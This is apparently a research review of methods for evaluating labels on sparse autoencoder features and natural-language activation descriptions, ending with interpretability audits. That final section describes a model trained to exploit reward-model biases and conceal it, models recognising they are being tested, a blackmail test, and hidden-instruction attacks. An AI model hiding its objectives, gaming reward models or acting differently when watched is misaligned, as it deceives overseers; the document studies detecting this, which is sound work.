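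Further training on differences helped Qwen much more than Gemma 3 12B. The researchers rewarded the verbalizer for naming the secret word on six of the fine-tuned versions, then tested it on seven others. For Qwen, the share of descriptions naming the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, and mentions of other versions' words stayed mostly below 2%. For Gemma, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

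Blasi Núñez and colleagues didn't label any SAE features, and their targets were single words or narrow kinds of advice that they knew in advance. A feature's contribution to an activation may also be smaller and harder to isolate than the effect of fine-tuning.

### Labelling a feature by its outputs

Even ideal controls give no evidence about how a feature affects the model's outputs. Šekrst and Geld use an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5 to show what a causal test adds. The researchers who ran it asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The answer would probably not have changed in that way if the label had been wrong about the feature's role.

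Such experiments take a lot of work, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed two cheaper ways to collect evidence about outputs.

VocabProj converts the feature's vector $v$ into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v)$$

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a final activation into scores for possible next tokens. A language model reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a label. Computing the scores takes a single matrix multiplication, but it ignores what the layers between the feature and the output do with the feature.

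TokenChange includes those layers. The researchers run the model on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each, then run it again with the feature fixed at a high value. They average the change in each token's score over all positions. A language model then labels the feature from the 20 tokens with the highest average change and the 20 with the lowest.

The labels were scored with the same kind of input and output tests that He and colleagues later used for SAEExplainer. In the SAEExplainer output test, guessing would be right 33% of the time.

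Labels from activating examples usually did better on the input test, and labels from VocabProj and TokenChange usually did better on the output test, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the methods generally gave the best results on both tests. For Gemma 2, the combinations scored 6–10% higher than the best single method on each test. The main exception was the input test for Llama neurons, where labels that another group had selected for high simulation scores did slightly better than the combinations.

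The method of combining the evidence also mattered. Giving the raw examples and token lists to one labelling model usually worked best for inputs, while placing the finished labels side by side worked best for outputs. Having a language model merge the separate labels into one smoother description gave worse results in every comparison.

Evidence about a feature's outputs can also help find inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took Gemma 2 features that had never been active on Neuronpedia's texts and built prompts from the tokens each feature promotes or suppresses. They found at least one activating prompt for 62% of the features from the main activations and 9% of those from MLP layers. Most of these features needed only the start-of-text marker followed by one token, so the prompts may not resemble the ordinary text in which such features matter.

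Both methods can describe only effects that show up as recognisable words. For example, a feature that tracks a token's position in a sentence might produce a list of tokens that makes no sense.

Choosing features by their effect on the output can also improve steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature an input score, for how well its promoted tokens match the text that activates it, and an output score, for how well they match its effect on generated text. Features with high output scores were much more effective for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the intended concept.

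### The effect can change with the strength

A single steering test can also mislead. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* varies the steering strength, and compares steering one feature with steering several together and with adding random directions.

One feature in Qwen3 1.7B had the label "AI self-disclaimer", because the texts that activated it most contained phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers asked the model questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, and collected 96 answers at each strength:

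| Amount of the feature's direction added | Answers containing a disclaimer |
| --- | --- |
| −1000 | 3.1% |
| −500 | 72.9% |
| 0 | 87.5% |
| +500 | 34.4% |
| +1000 | 0% |

The label predicts that steering the disclaimer feature negatively reduces disclaimers, but not that strengthening the feature removes them. At +500, the model instead wrote about being deep in contemplation. The researchers conclude that the label describes when the feature is normally active, not its causal effect.

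The Qwen evidence is hard to interpret, though. Only 12 of the 96 answers steered at +500 were free of repeated phrases by the researchers' measure, compared with 89 without steering. For another Qwen feature, a similar-looking drop came from the model breaking down, and 89% of the outputs turned into loops or nonsense.

The researchers consider a feature in Gemma 2 2B their clean example. Its label was also about AI disclaimers. At a steering strength of −200, disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, the share of answers in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%, and the text stayed fluent. This is weaker evidence against the label than it appears, because weakening a disclaimer feature should reduce disclaimers, and some other style had to replace them. SAE features like this one also can't have negative activations, so subtracting more than the feature's natural contribution creates a state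 that the feature could never produce. The Qwen result contradicts its label more directly but is less readable.

Testing features one at a time can also miss effects that appear only when several are suppressed together. Suppressing any one of three Qwen features left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. With all three suppressed, 7 of 72 outputs kept the format of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes. Adding random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount produced 6 such outputs in 2,400, and suppressing five other sets of three features produced none in 360. Perhaps each feature can partly compensate when another is suppressed, in which case steering one at a time would make all three look unimportant. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, suppressing one feature strongly enough did about as much damage as suppressing three.

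The researchers don't estimate how often labels fail in this way. They screened 50 Qwen features and found one more candidate, which they rejected after reading the outputs. They also took their labels from a limited set of prompts, so a broader collection of text might have revealed the contemplative side of the disclaimer feature.

### DAFI

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, label the two ends of a feature separately and then ask how they are connected. Their system, DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation), is a language model agent that runs its own experiments on each feature:

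1. It collects activating examples from Neuronpedia, or inserts tokens from the whole vocabulary into a short template such as "The" followed by the token, and records which ones activate the feature.
2. It proposes an input label, writes prompts that should activate the feature, and writes closely related prompts that should not.
3. It changes the feature's strength in texts where the feature is already active, usually at the most active token, and records which next tokens become more or less likely.
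4. It proposes an output label and an explanation of how the input and output are related.
5. It scores all three, works out which part failed, and revises that part or gathers more evidence. It can do this for up to ten rounds.

The related prompts in the second step are matched controls. If 90% of the intended prompts activate the feature and 60% of the related ones leave it inactive, the input score is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.72. The label passes only if both percentages are at least 80%, so "recipes" would fail for the measurement feature if the agent tried recipes without measurements. The output score rises when the label covers tokens that become more likely, and falls when it covers tokens that become less likely.

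On 100 Gemma 2 2B features, DAFI's output score was 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. But DAFI used about 150 times as many language model tokens per feature, and could keep revising its labels using the score as feedback.

Of 250 features, 215 passed on both inputs and outputs. Liu and colleagues sorted them by how the two labels were related:

| Relation | Share | Active on | Promotes |
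| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same meaning | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Different but connected | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | "progress" and related words | "whilst", "enquiry" |

An ordinary label can be right even when a feature's input and output meanings differ, as they did for 70.7% of the features. A language model is trained to predict what comes next, so a tourism feature should promote places that tourists visit. The figure also depends on how different the two meanings must be to count. Liu and colleagues count them as different for a feature that is active on legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes", but many people would be happy to label it "legal citations". For the 7% with no established connection between the two meanings, an input label gives no useful idea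 of the output.

Knowing both what activates a feature and how it affects the output had some practical value. Liu and colleagues used DAFI's results to choose features for steering towards 500 concepts. Steering with the chosen features scored 23.2% higher than using every feature, averaged over different cut-offs for how many features to keep. A filter based on the output score from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* did slightly worse than no filter on this test, so a single measure of output effects may not be enough for choosing features.

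### What the weights show

The weights of the SAE and the model provide evidence that doesn't depend on the choice of texts. Liu and Deng compare a feature's encoder weights with the model's input embeddings to find which tokens should activate it, and its decoder direction with the output vocabulary to find which tokens it should promote. They call a feature semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. One such feature promotes "freezer", "ice" and "frozen", and another promotes "your" in several languages.

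By this standard, about a quarter of the Gemma 2 features examined had coherent output tokens. The exact share means little, because each threshold is the median for one layer. The requirement for similar spellings is also strict. DAFI's tourism feature would probably fail it, since "Malibu" and "Kauai" are spelled so differently.

In Llama 3.1 8B, features in early layers tend to match coherent input tokens but almost never coherent output tokens, and those in late layers do the opposite. A method that uses only input tokens or only output tokens would therefore miss many features that the other kind could explain.

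Liu and Deng checked the output predictions by removing features from texts that strongly activated them. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable non-semantic feature did.

Some features affect which earlier positions in the text a transformer draws information from. Each attention head determines this by comparing a "query" from one position with "keys" from earlier ones. Liu and Deng multiplied decoder directions by the next layer's query and key weights to estimate how features would influence attention. They found some that would direct over 95% of a head's attention to ten other features, and some that would attract an unusually large share. Removing the first kind typically affected attention at least 43 times as much as removing a comparable feature. For the second kind, the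 effect was at least nine times as large.

A verbalizer might describe a feature as "semicolons in contracts", which could be true of its inputs but omit that the feature helps the model locate the start of a clause when processing later words. VocabProj might miss this role too, because the feature need not promote any recognisable tokens. The analysis of the weights is also incomplete, because it covers only attention in the next layer.

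### Why one label may need two parts

The different kinds of evidence support different claims:

| Evidence | Claim it can support |
| --- | --- |
| Descriptions compared with random controls | The feature tends to be active in this kind of text |
| Activations when topic and token vary separately | This property activates the feature, and not something that usually accompanies it |
| Projection onto the vocabulary | The feature's direction favours these tokens, if later layers don't change the effect |
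| Token changes under steering | Strengthening the feature makes these tokens more likely, at the strengths and in the texts tested |
| Removing the feature where it is naturally active | The feature contributes to this output, or to this pattern of attention, in these texts |

Generated descriptions of activations mostly provide the first kind of evidence, even when they appear to explain what the model is about to do. A label that also makes a claim about outputs needs the kinds of evidence listed further down the table.

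One phrase is enough when the texts that activate a feature match the outputs it promotes, as with the masonry feature. Otherwise, a label such as "active on tourism; promotes names of destinations" is clearer than "tourism" and easier to test, because each half can be checked separately. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that merging the labels into one description lowered the scores, which supports keeping the halves separate. If nobody has tested the outputs, the second half should be "unknown".

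## Would another feature, or a random one, get the same label?

A label can describe its feature correctly and still fit many other features equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this descriptive collision. It is the reverse of polysemanticity, in which one feature has several meanings.

### How often features share a label

McCann reanalysed 722 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, a very small open model. Experts had labelled the features by hand for an earlier study of how features work together. They used only 235 different labels, an average of 3.07 features per label. Of the 722 features, 82.1% shared their label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns".

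The average of 3.07 understates the problem because it counts a label used once the same as a label used 101 times. A randomly chosen feature shares its label with at least 20 others on average.

McCann also measures how much a label narrows down which feature it belongs to. If $N$ is the number of features and $n_a$ is the number with label $a$, the label provides

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

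bits of information. Suppose there are eight features, four with the label "plural nouns" and four with labels of their own. Identifying one of eight features takes 3 bits. Half of the time the label leaves four candidates, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, and otherwise it leaves none. The average uncertainty is 1 bit, so the label provides 2 of the 3 bits.

For the 722 features, the labels provide 6.65 of a possible 9.50 bits, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features.

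These figures don't measure how common collisions are in a whole dictionary. The 15 most common labels all concern singular and plural forms or gender, so the features came from a narrow range of subjects. On the other hand, the count includes only exact matches, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different labels. A full dictionary also has far more features that could share each label.

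The count also includes features from different layers and from both models. A reader could tell those apart by location, but many features share both a label and a location. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from 18 locations, an average of about 5.6 each, and ten features labelled "she" all come from a single location.

McCann expects collisions to be more common among machine-written labels but didn't measure them. At least one feature, the event listener feature in Pepper and colleagues' data, shared its label with 50 others.

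### Why summarising makes collisions more likely

If a labelling method uses only $k$ different labels, its labels can provide at most $\log_2 k$ bits of information about which feature is being described. Identifying one of 131,072 features takes 17 bits. A summariser that used 5,000 different phrases could provide at most 12.3 bits, so each phrase would be shared by 26 features on average.

Summarising the descriptions can't add information about which feature is which, and the details it loses are often the ones that distinguish similar features. For example, the experts noted that some "plural nouns" features were active in algebra, some in scientific text and some in several languages, while others predicted words like "are" and "were". A summary that keeps only what most descriptions share would reduce many of these to "plural nouns" again.

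Random controls make similar features more likely to get the same label. They favour words that distinguish a feature from ordinary text, and similar features usually differ from ordinary text in the same way. Merging synonyms and setting a minimum count add to the problem by removing rare, specific words, although there are good reasons to do both.

The usual scores do little to discourage this. In the automated test in *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, a language model reads a label and 14 passages and predicts which of them activate the feature. Ten of the passages are random. "Plural nouns in algebra" has little advantage over "plural nouns" if none of the ten contains a plural noun outside algebra. (The test is also easier than it looks. If the random passages are all inactive, a model that always answers "inactive" is right 71% of the time.)

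McCann proves that two features with the same label and the same pattern of activity on the test texts must get the same detection score. This is true but not very informative, because no label about inputs could distinguish two such features on those texts. The more important cases are features that overlap without being identical, and for these McCann proposes a discrimination score:

1. Find the features whose activity overlaps most with that of the target feature.
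2. For each of these neighbours, collect texts that activate the target but not the neighbour, and texts that do the reverse.
3. Give a language model the target's label and one text of each kind, and have it rate how likely each text is to activate the target.
4. Calculate how often the text that really activates the target gets the higher rating.

A label that fits both features equally well should score about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the test needs 64 ratings per feature. McCann hasn't run it on real labels.

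A proposal that needs less computation is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This seems too crude, because a "plural nouns" label with a score of 0.95 would drop to 0.009, but rewording it as "nouns in the plural" would restore the full score without making the label more specific.

### When a shared label is harmless

Some features share a label because they do much the same thing. For example, a feature in layer 10 may act much like one in layer 12 because information carries over between layers. McCann acknowledges that these shared labels can reveal something about the model.

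SAEs can also learn near-duplicate features within a layer. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call a dictionary redundant if different features have nearly identical decoder directions. They found that the features that account for the most total activation were more redundant and harder to interpret than the rest. In the median SAE they examined, the ten most frequently active features contributed 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs they contributed over 30%. If redundant features share labels, duplicate labels will be especially common among the features that matter most to the reconstruction.

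In other cases, two features divide a concept without a meaningful boundary. For example, each might respond to an arbitrary half of the vocabulary of mathematics. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this incoherent splitting in *DECODE*. Each feature looks fine when examined alone, so their system shows people pairs of features with similar decoder directions and asks whether the activating examples differ in any meaningful way. If they don't, "mathematics" is about as good a label as either feature can have, and the problem is in the SAE. If one feature responds to algebra and the other to geometry, the labels should be more specific.

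Researchers can test whether two features function similarly by checking whether they are active on the same texts, have similar decoder directions and have the same effect on the output when removed. Ronge and colleagues' two coffee features have nearly identical labels but would fail such a test.

Whether a shared label matters also depends on how people use it. Someone looking for texts about plurals can use any of several similar features. But if suppressing one "plural nouns" feature changes nothing, the model may still be using plurality through the others. The three Qwen features, for example, had a visible effect only when suppressed together.

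We can also learn only a limited amount about the model from the identity of an individual feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. A label that distinguishes a feature from all its neighbours may therefore describe how one SAE divides up a concept that another SAE would divide differently.

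### Features from untrained networks

A more worrying possibility is that a network that has learned nothing could produce features with equally good labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

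| Version | What differs |
| --- | --- |
| Trained | Nothing |
| Fully randomised | Random numbers replace all the weights, with the same mean and variance as the originals |
| Randomised except embeddings | The same, but the model keeps its trained input and output embeddings |
| Step 0 | The weights are those the model had before any training |
| Control | The weights are trained, but each token gets a new random embedding every time it appears |

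Llama 3.1 70B labelled a sample of 100 features from each SAE, using their activating examples, and then took the fuzzing test. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The trained and randomised versions differed more in smaller models. Bricken and colleagues had also found that scores of a similar kind clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

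It may seem strange that a random network has any features to label, but the input text already has structure. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few token-like components, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. A random weight matrix $W$ turns it into

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which has the same sparse $z$ and different directions. An SAE can therefore still find features for particular tokens. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks can make data look sparser than it was, but they don't know which explanation matters more for language models.

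Trained models had more sophisticated features than randomised ones. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly a feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature that responds to only one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. It rose in later layers of the trained models, but in randomised models it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way. The randomised models' best-scoring features tended to respond to very few tokens, and only the trained models had many features that responded to varied tokens and still scored well.

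Some of the published labels were poor even though the features looked simple. One feature from a randomised model was active on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov", but its label described common nouns, proper nouns and adjectives in various contexts.

Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the model learned, though they don't claim that SAEs fail to find learned features. They recommend routinely using a random network as a baseline.

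### Replies and later tests

Commenters in a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, mostly accepted the result but blamed the scoring method. One pointed out that a feature for a single token is the easiest kind to label and predict. Another would have bet strongly that features from random networks are much worse. The entropy results support both comments, but they defend SAEs rather than the scores. If a feature for the word "papers" can score as well as one for an abstract idea, we can't tell from a high score which kind we have.

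Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made parts of the SAE random. They trained three versions of the SAE on Gemma 2 2B, each with a different restriction. The first fixed the decoder directions at random values. The second, called "soft-frozen", let each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. The third fixed the encoder directions, so the only things training could adjust were when each feature switched on and what it contributed to the reconstruction.

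GPT-4o mini labelled 200 features from each SAE, then judged 50 active and 50 inactive passages per feature. For one common type of SAE, the soft-frozen version averaged 0.88 and the normally trained version averaged 0.90.

This sounds damning, but a soft-frozen direction is far from random. A direction $d$ at the 0.8 limit has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random start and $u$ can be any direction at right angles to it. It can therefore have a similarity of about 0.6 with a meaningful direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn, and the encoder determines which passages activate a feature, which is all that this test measures.

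Fixing the encoder is a better test of labels for inputs, and the results were much worse, with only about 30% of those features scoring above 0.7. A nearly random direction can still sometimes get a label that passes. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the label test from *SAEBench* five times on one SAE with different random seeds. The average score was not noisy: it was 0.839, with a standard deviation of only 0.004. A score this repeatable can still fail to measure whether the features are learned. Chanin checked several other SAE scores against artificial data with known features, but couldn't check label scores this way because the artificial features have no meaning in natural language.

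### Feature sensitivity

People who label a feature "watermelons" after looking only at passages where it is active won't notice any mentions of watermelons it misses, though the label suggests that it is active on all of them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines sensitivity as the chance that a feature is active on a new text similar to its activating examples.

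A text written to fit the label might fail to activate the feature because the label is wrong, which is a separate problem from the one being tested. The researchers therefore left the label out of the prompt. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 activating examples, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the feature. When they added automatic labels to the prompt, fewer of the texts activated the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

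Of 10,000 features sampled from an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, only 2,061 remained after rare features and those that stopped responding to shortened examples were excluded. Most of these had high sensitivity, meaning they were active on a large share of the new texts. But of the 1,347 with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on no more than a fifth.

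Ten texts per feature is a small sample, but chance alone doesn't explain the number of features that were active on half or fewer of their texts. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.9 and the texts were independent, we would expect only about two of the 1,347 features to be active on so few.

Bad generated texts don't seem to explain it either. Human judges compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with real examples that activate it, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the real examples, versus 83% of generated texts that did activate the feature.

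Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity, averaging 0.85–0.87 for SAEs with a million features, compared with 0.92–0.94 for those with 65,000. One possible reason is feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "maths" stays inactive when a more specific one such as "algebra" is active. Near-duplicate features could also lower sensitivity by splitting a concept's examples between them, but they are probably not the main cause, because Tian and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between a feature's sensitivity and how similar its decoder direction is to the nearest other one.

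If a feature has low sensitivity, the label "active on some mentions of watermelons" may be accurate when "watermelons" is not. Describing more positions where the feature is active would not show which label is correct.

### Testing a feature without a label

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* tests a feature's examples directly, to tell a bad label from a feature with no pattern. In its intruder test, a judge sees four passages that activate the feature and one that activates other features but not this one, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing is right 20% of the time.

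The researchers took the test themselves on 105 features from SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. They were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on about one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the researchers' scores.

A version that needs less computation uses an embedding model to check whether an activating passage is more similar to other activating passages than to inactive ones. Its correlation with the human scores rose from 0.42 to 0.78 after the researchers fine-tuned the embedding model for the task. Among the scores that use labels, fuzzing had a correlation of 0.77 with the human scores, and detection had a correlation of 0.48.

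Combining the intruder test with an ordinary label score helps identify what went wrong:

| Intruder test | Label score | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | The examples share a pattern, and the label captures at least part of it |
| High | Low | The label misses the pattern, or the scorer misapplies the label |
| Low | Low | The feature has no obvious pattern, so a new label probably won't help |
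| Low | High | The pattern is too subtle to see in five passages, or one of the scores is wrong |

Running the intruder test on the 40 features in the baez experiment would have helped show whether the near-chance scores came from the labels or the features.

The intruder test doesn't solve the other problems in this section. A single-token feature from a random network should pass easily, especially since the test marks the active tokens. A feature that shares its pattern with 100 others could pass too, because the intruder is usually about something unrelated.

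### Controls for labels from generated descriptions

The easiest control is to shuffle the labels, so that each is scored on a different feature's passages. If the correct labels average 0.62 on detection and the shuffled ones average 0.58, only 0.04 of the score depends on having the right label. Shuffling among features with similar subjects is stricter, because a label that identifies only the subject will score equally well on the wrong feature.

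In a related test, a judge chooses which of 40 labels best fits each feature's held-out passages. Guessing would be right for about one feature in 40, so ten correct matches would be strong evidence that the labels are informative, even if their individual scores were mediocre.

Labelling random directions tests the whole procedure. Any direction has positions where its dot product with the activation is highest. A verbalizer will write fluent descriptions of those positions, and a summariser will produce a label from them. The random directions should have the same overall statistics as real activations, and a threshold should make them active about as often as real features. If their labels score as well as those of SAE features, the procedure doesn't distinguish the two. Shuffling the SAE's decoder directions is a sensible control for claims about outputs, but not for labels that describe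 inputs, because it leaves the encoder unchanged and every feature stays active on the same texts.

Testing the method on a network with random weights shows how much of a score comes from the text rather than from anything the model learned. This is easy when a model writes the descriptions by captioning the text, but harder with an NLA. An NLA's verbalizer normally starts as a copy of the target model, and a copy of a random network can't produce coherent text. Researchers would have to train an ordinary language model to turn the random network's activations into descriptions.

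Nearest-neighbour features are the best test for collisions and can also help in writing the label. Suppose 70% of a feature's descriptions mention plural nouns and 40% mention algebra, while for its nearest neighbour the figures are 68% and 3%. "Plural nouns" could easily distinguish the feature best from random controls, but "algebra" does so by a wide margin when the controls are descriptions of positions where only the neighbour is active. The label "plural nouns, mainly in algebra" uses both comparisons and is less likely to also fit the neighbour.

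## What have summaries of descriptions been used for, and did the findings hold up?

So far, researchers have mostly used generated descriptions to audit models, or investigate them for unwanted behaviour, often before release. An auditor describes activations at many positions in a transcript (a record of a conversation or task), then counts or summarises the descriptions to draw conclusions about the model's state. Feature labelling differs in that it chooses positions by whether a particular feature is active, but the aggregation step is much the same. Some audits also have an outside check on the result, which feature labels usually lack.

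### Language names in five transcripts

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took five such transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, and searched their NLA descriptions for language names. The name of the language Claude eventually switched to appeared in the descriptions well before Claude wrote anything in it. References to other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer wasn't just inclined to mention foreign languages.

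In the Russian case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" in the prompt, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so that word doesn't seem to explain the switch.

The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to detect signs of the user's "real" language. The researchers later found such examples in the training data.

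This is a good outside check because the faulty data exist independently of the NLA. However, the counts only established that Claude represented the language early, and the researchers inferred the link to the training data. The counts also covered only transcripts where Claude had switched languages, so they don't show how often the same pattern appears when Claude continues in English. Retraining without the faulty examples would be the most direct test of whether they caused the switching.

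Torrielli and colleagues provide stronger evidence for counting words in this way, because they knew the right answers. They fine-tuned three copies of each of four models, each copy to hint at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They then gave all the copies of a model the same prompts, which contained none of the words, so the text couldn't explain any difference between the copies' descriptions. At positions in these prompts, 12–25% of the descriptions named the copy's own word, and at most 2.8% named another copy's.

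### Terms for a hidden objective

In another case, researchers had planted the hidden fact. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

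Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA for this model on ordinary text that didn't include the documents. They gave the model nine prompts, such as "What is your hidden goal?" and a request for an omelette recipe, and used the NLA to describe the activation at the token that marks the start of the model's reply. Terms related to the hidden objective generally became more common in the descriptions as the NLA trained, and some descriptions named the Oxford study.

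The increase was uneven, with a spike about halfway through training that the researchers can't explain, though they suggest it might be noise in the word matching. The same activations can therefore give quite different counts depending on when NLA training stops.

The results also depended on the layer. These terms came from an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the network. Descriptions from NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor with only the later layer could have concluded that the model had unrelated odd preferences. For feature labels too, a term's absence from descriptions at one layer is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

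The researchers also knew which terms to count. In a more realistic test, an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover the objective for itself. With an NLA, the agent sometimes succeeded without any access to the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) puts the success rate at 12–15%, or four to five times the baselines. When the agent could search the documents that contained the fictional study, but not later training data, ordinary search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

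The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so some of this may have come from what it had itself learned about the study. That would be a problem when labelling a feature, but it hardly matters when the aim is to find out what the model has learned.

### One description in 50

The third case concerns whether Claude recognises that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in normal use, and it may not mention its suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in each transcript and described the activation at each. A language model then checked each description for references to a test. The researchers marked a transcript as test-aware if at least one description referred to a test.

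This rule classed 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts (4%) as test-aware. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the descriptions may have been right about the subject without showing that Claude thought it was being tested. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 Claude never voiced suspicion that it was being tested. According to Dubach, the rate was 26% on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering problems, and under 1% on real conversations from Claude's website.

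These percentages depend heavily on the number 50. If each description has a chance $p$ of referring to a test, and the descriptions are independent, the chance of marking a transcript after $n$ descriptions is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The values of $p$ below are ones that would give rates of about 4% and 26% with 50 descriptions:

| Chance for one description | 10 descriptions | 50 descriptions | 200 descriptions |
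| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.08% | 0.8% | 4% | 15% |
| 0.6% | 6% | 26% | 70% |

Real descriptions of one transcript aren't independent, so the rates would probably rise more slowly than this, but they would still rise without any change in the model. A rate of 26% therefore doesn't mean that Claude recognised 26% of the tests, or that it thought there was a 26% chance of being in one. The researchers call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the rates only to compare one set of transcripts with another.

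Even comparisons can mislead when transcripts differ in length. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, Claude voiced its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The responses were thousands of tokens long and the suspicion was only a small part of each, so a sample of 50 random positions could easily miss it. The 4% baseline is also imprecise, because it comes from 2 marked transcripts out of 50, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 14%.

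Choosing better positions would help. When Torrielli and colleagues found nearly as many threats from 5% of the positions as from all of them, they had chosen those positions with a simple classifier that used only the structure of the chat. The table compares this with random choice, giving success as a share of what describing every position would achieve:

| Texts | Random positions, one relevant description needed | Chosen positions, one needed | Chosen positions, three needed |
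| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden instructions | 76% | 99.5% | 78.5% |
| Secret words | 59% | 95.8% | 56.8% |
| Attempts to extract an access code | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Requiring three relevant descriptions partly protects against a single false one but misses many more cases. The transcripts were short, so 5% was often only 4 to 13 positions.

The last row is the least informative, even though it looks best. The model's normal instructions in those transcripts were to protect an access code, and the judge counted descriptions of the model following them as relevant even when there was no attack. Between 68% and 86% of all descriptions counted as relevant, so an any-of-50 rule would mark almost every such transcript, harmless or not.

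### Does the count measure a belief?

Because nobody can directly observe whether Claude believes it is being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the rate of test-aware transcripts changed when the belief should have changed. They rewrote the prompts in 11 evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several differences were small enough to be noise. In six evaluations, steering Claude towards a representation of being tested raised the rate, and steering away from that representation lowered it.

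Šekrst and Geld reply that the results would look the same if the activations encoded only how artificial the prompt was, or that it was formatted like a benchmark. The objection is convincing for the rewritten prompts, because the rewriting changed exactly those properties. One description that counted as test-aware was "Consistent with swebench task format", but a model could recognise a format without drawing any conclusion about its situation.

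The steering result is harder to explain by formatting, because the researchers made the steering vector by comparing two similar prompts, only one of which said the model was being tested. But they added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA describes, so the verbalizer may have described what they added. That would show that the verbalizer can recognise the concept of a test, but not that the concept functions as a belief when Claude is actually being tested.

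### When descriptions are more useful than the text

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing used facts about authors to test whether descriptions do more than repeat what is in a text. The documents were blog posts by people in three age groups, prose from three periods between 1700 and 1920, and English essays by speakers of nine native languages. Bazzani and Mossing removed any document that gave the answer away. Qwen3-8B then had to identify the author's age group, period or native language, either from the text or from NLA descriptions of its own activations on that text.

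Qwen did better when working from the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. It had 32 to 64 descriptions per document, eight for each of only four to eight random positions.

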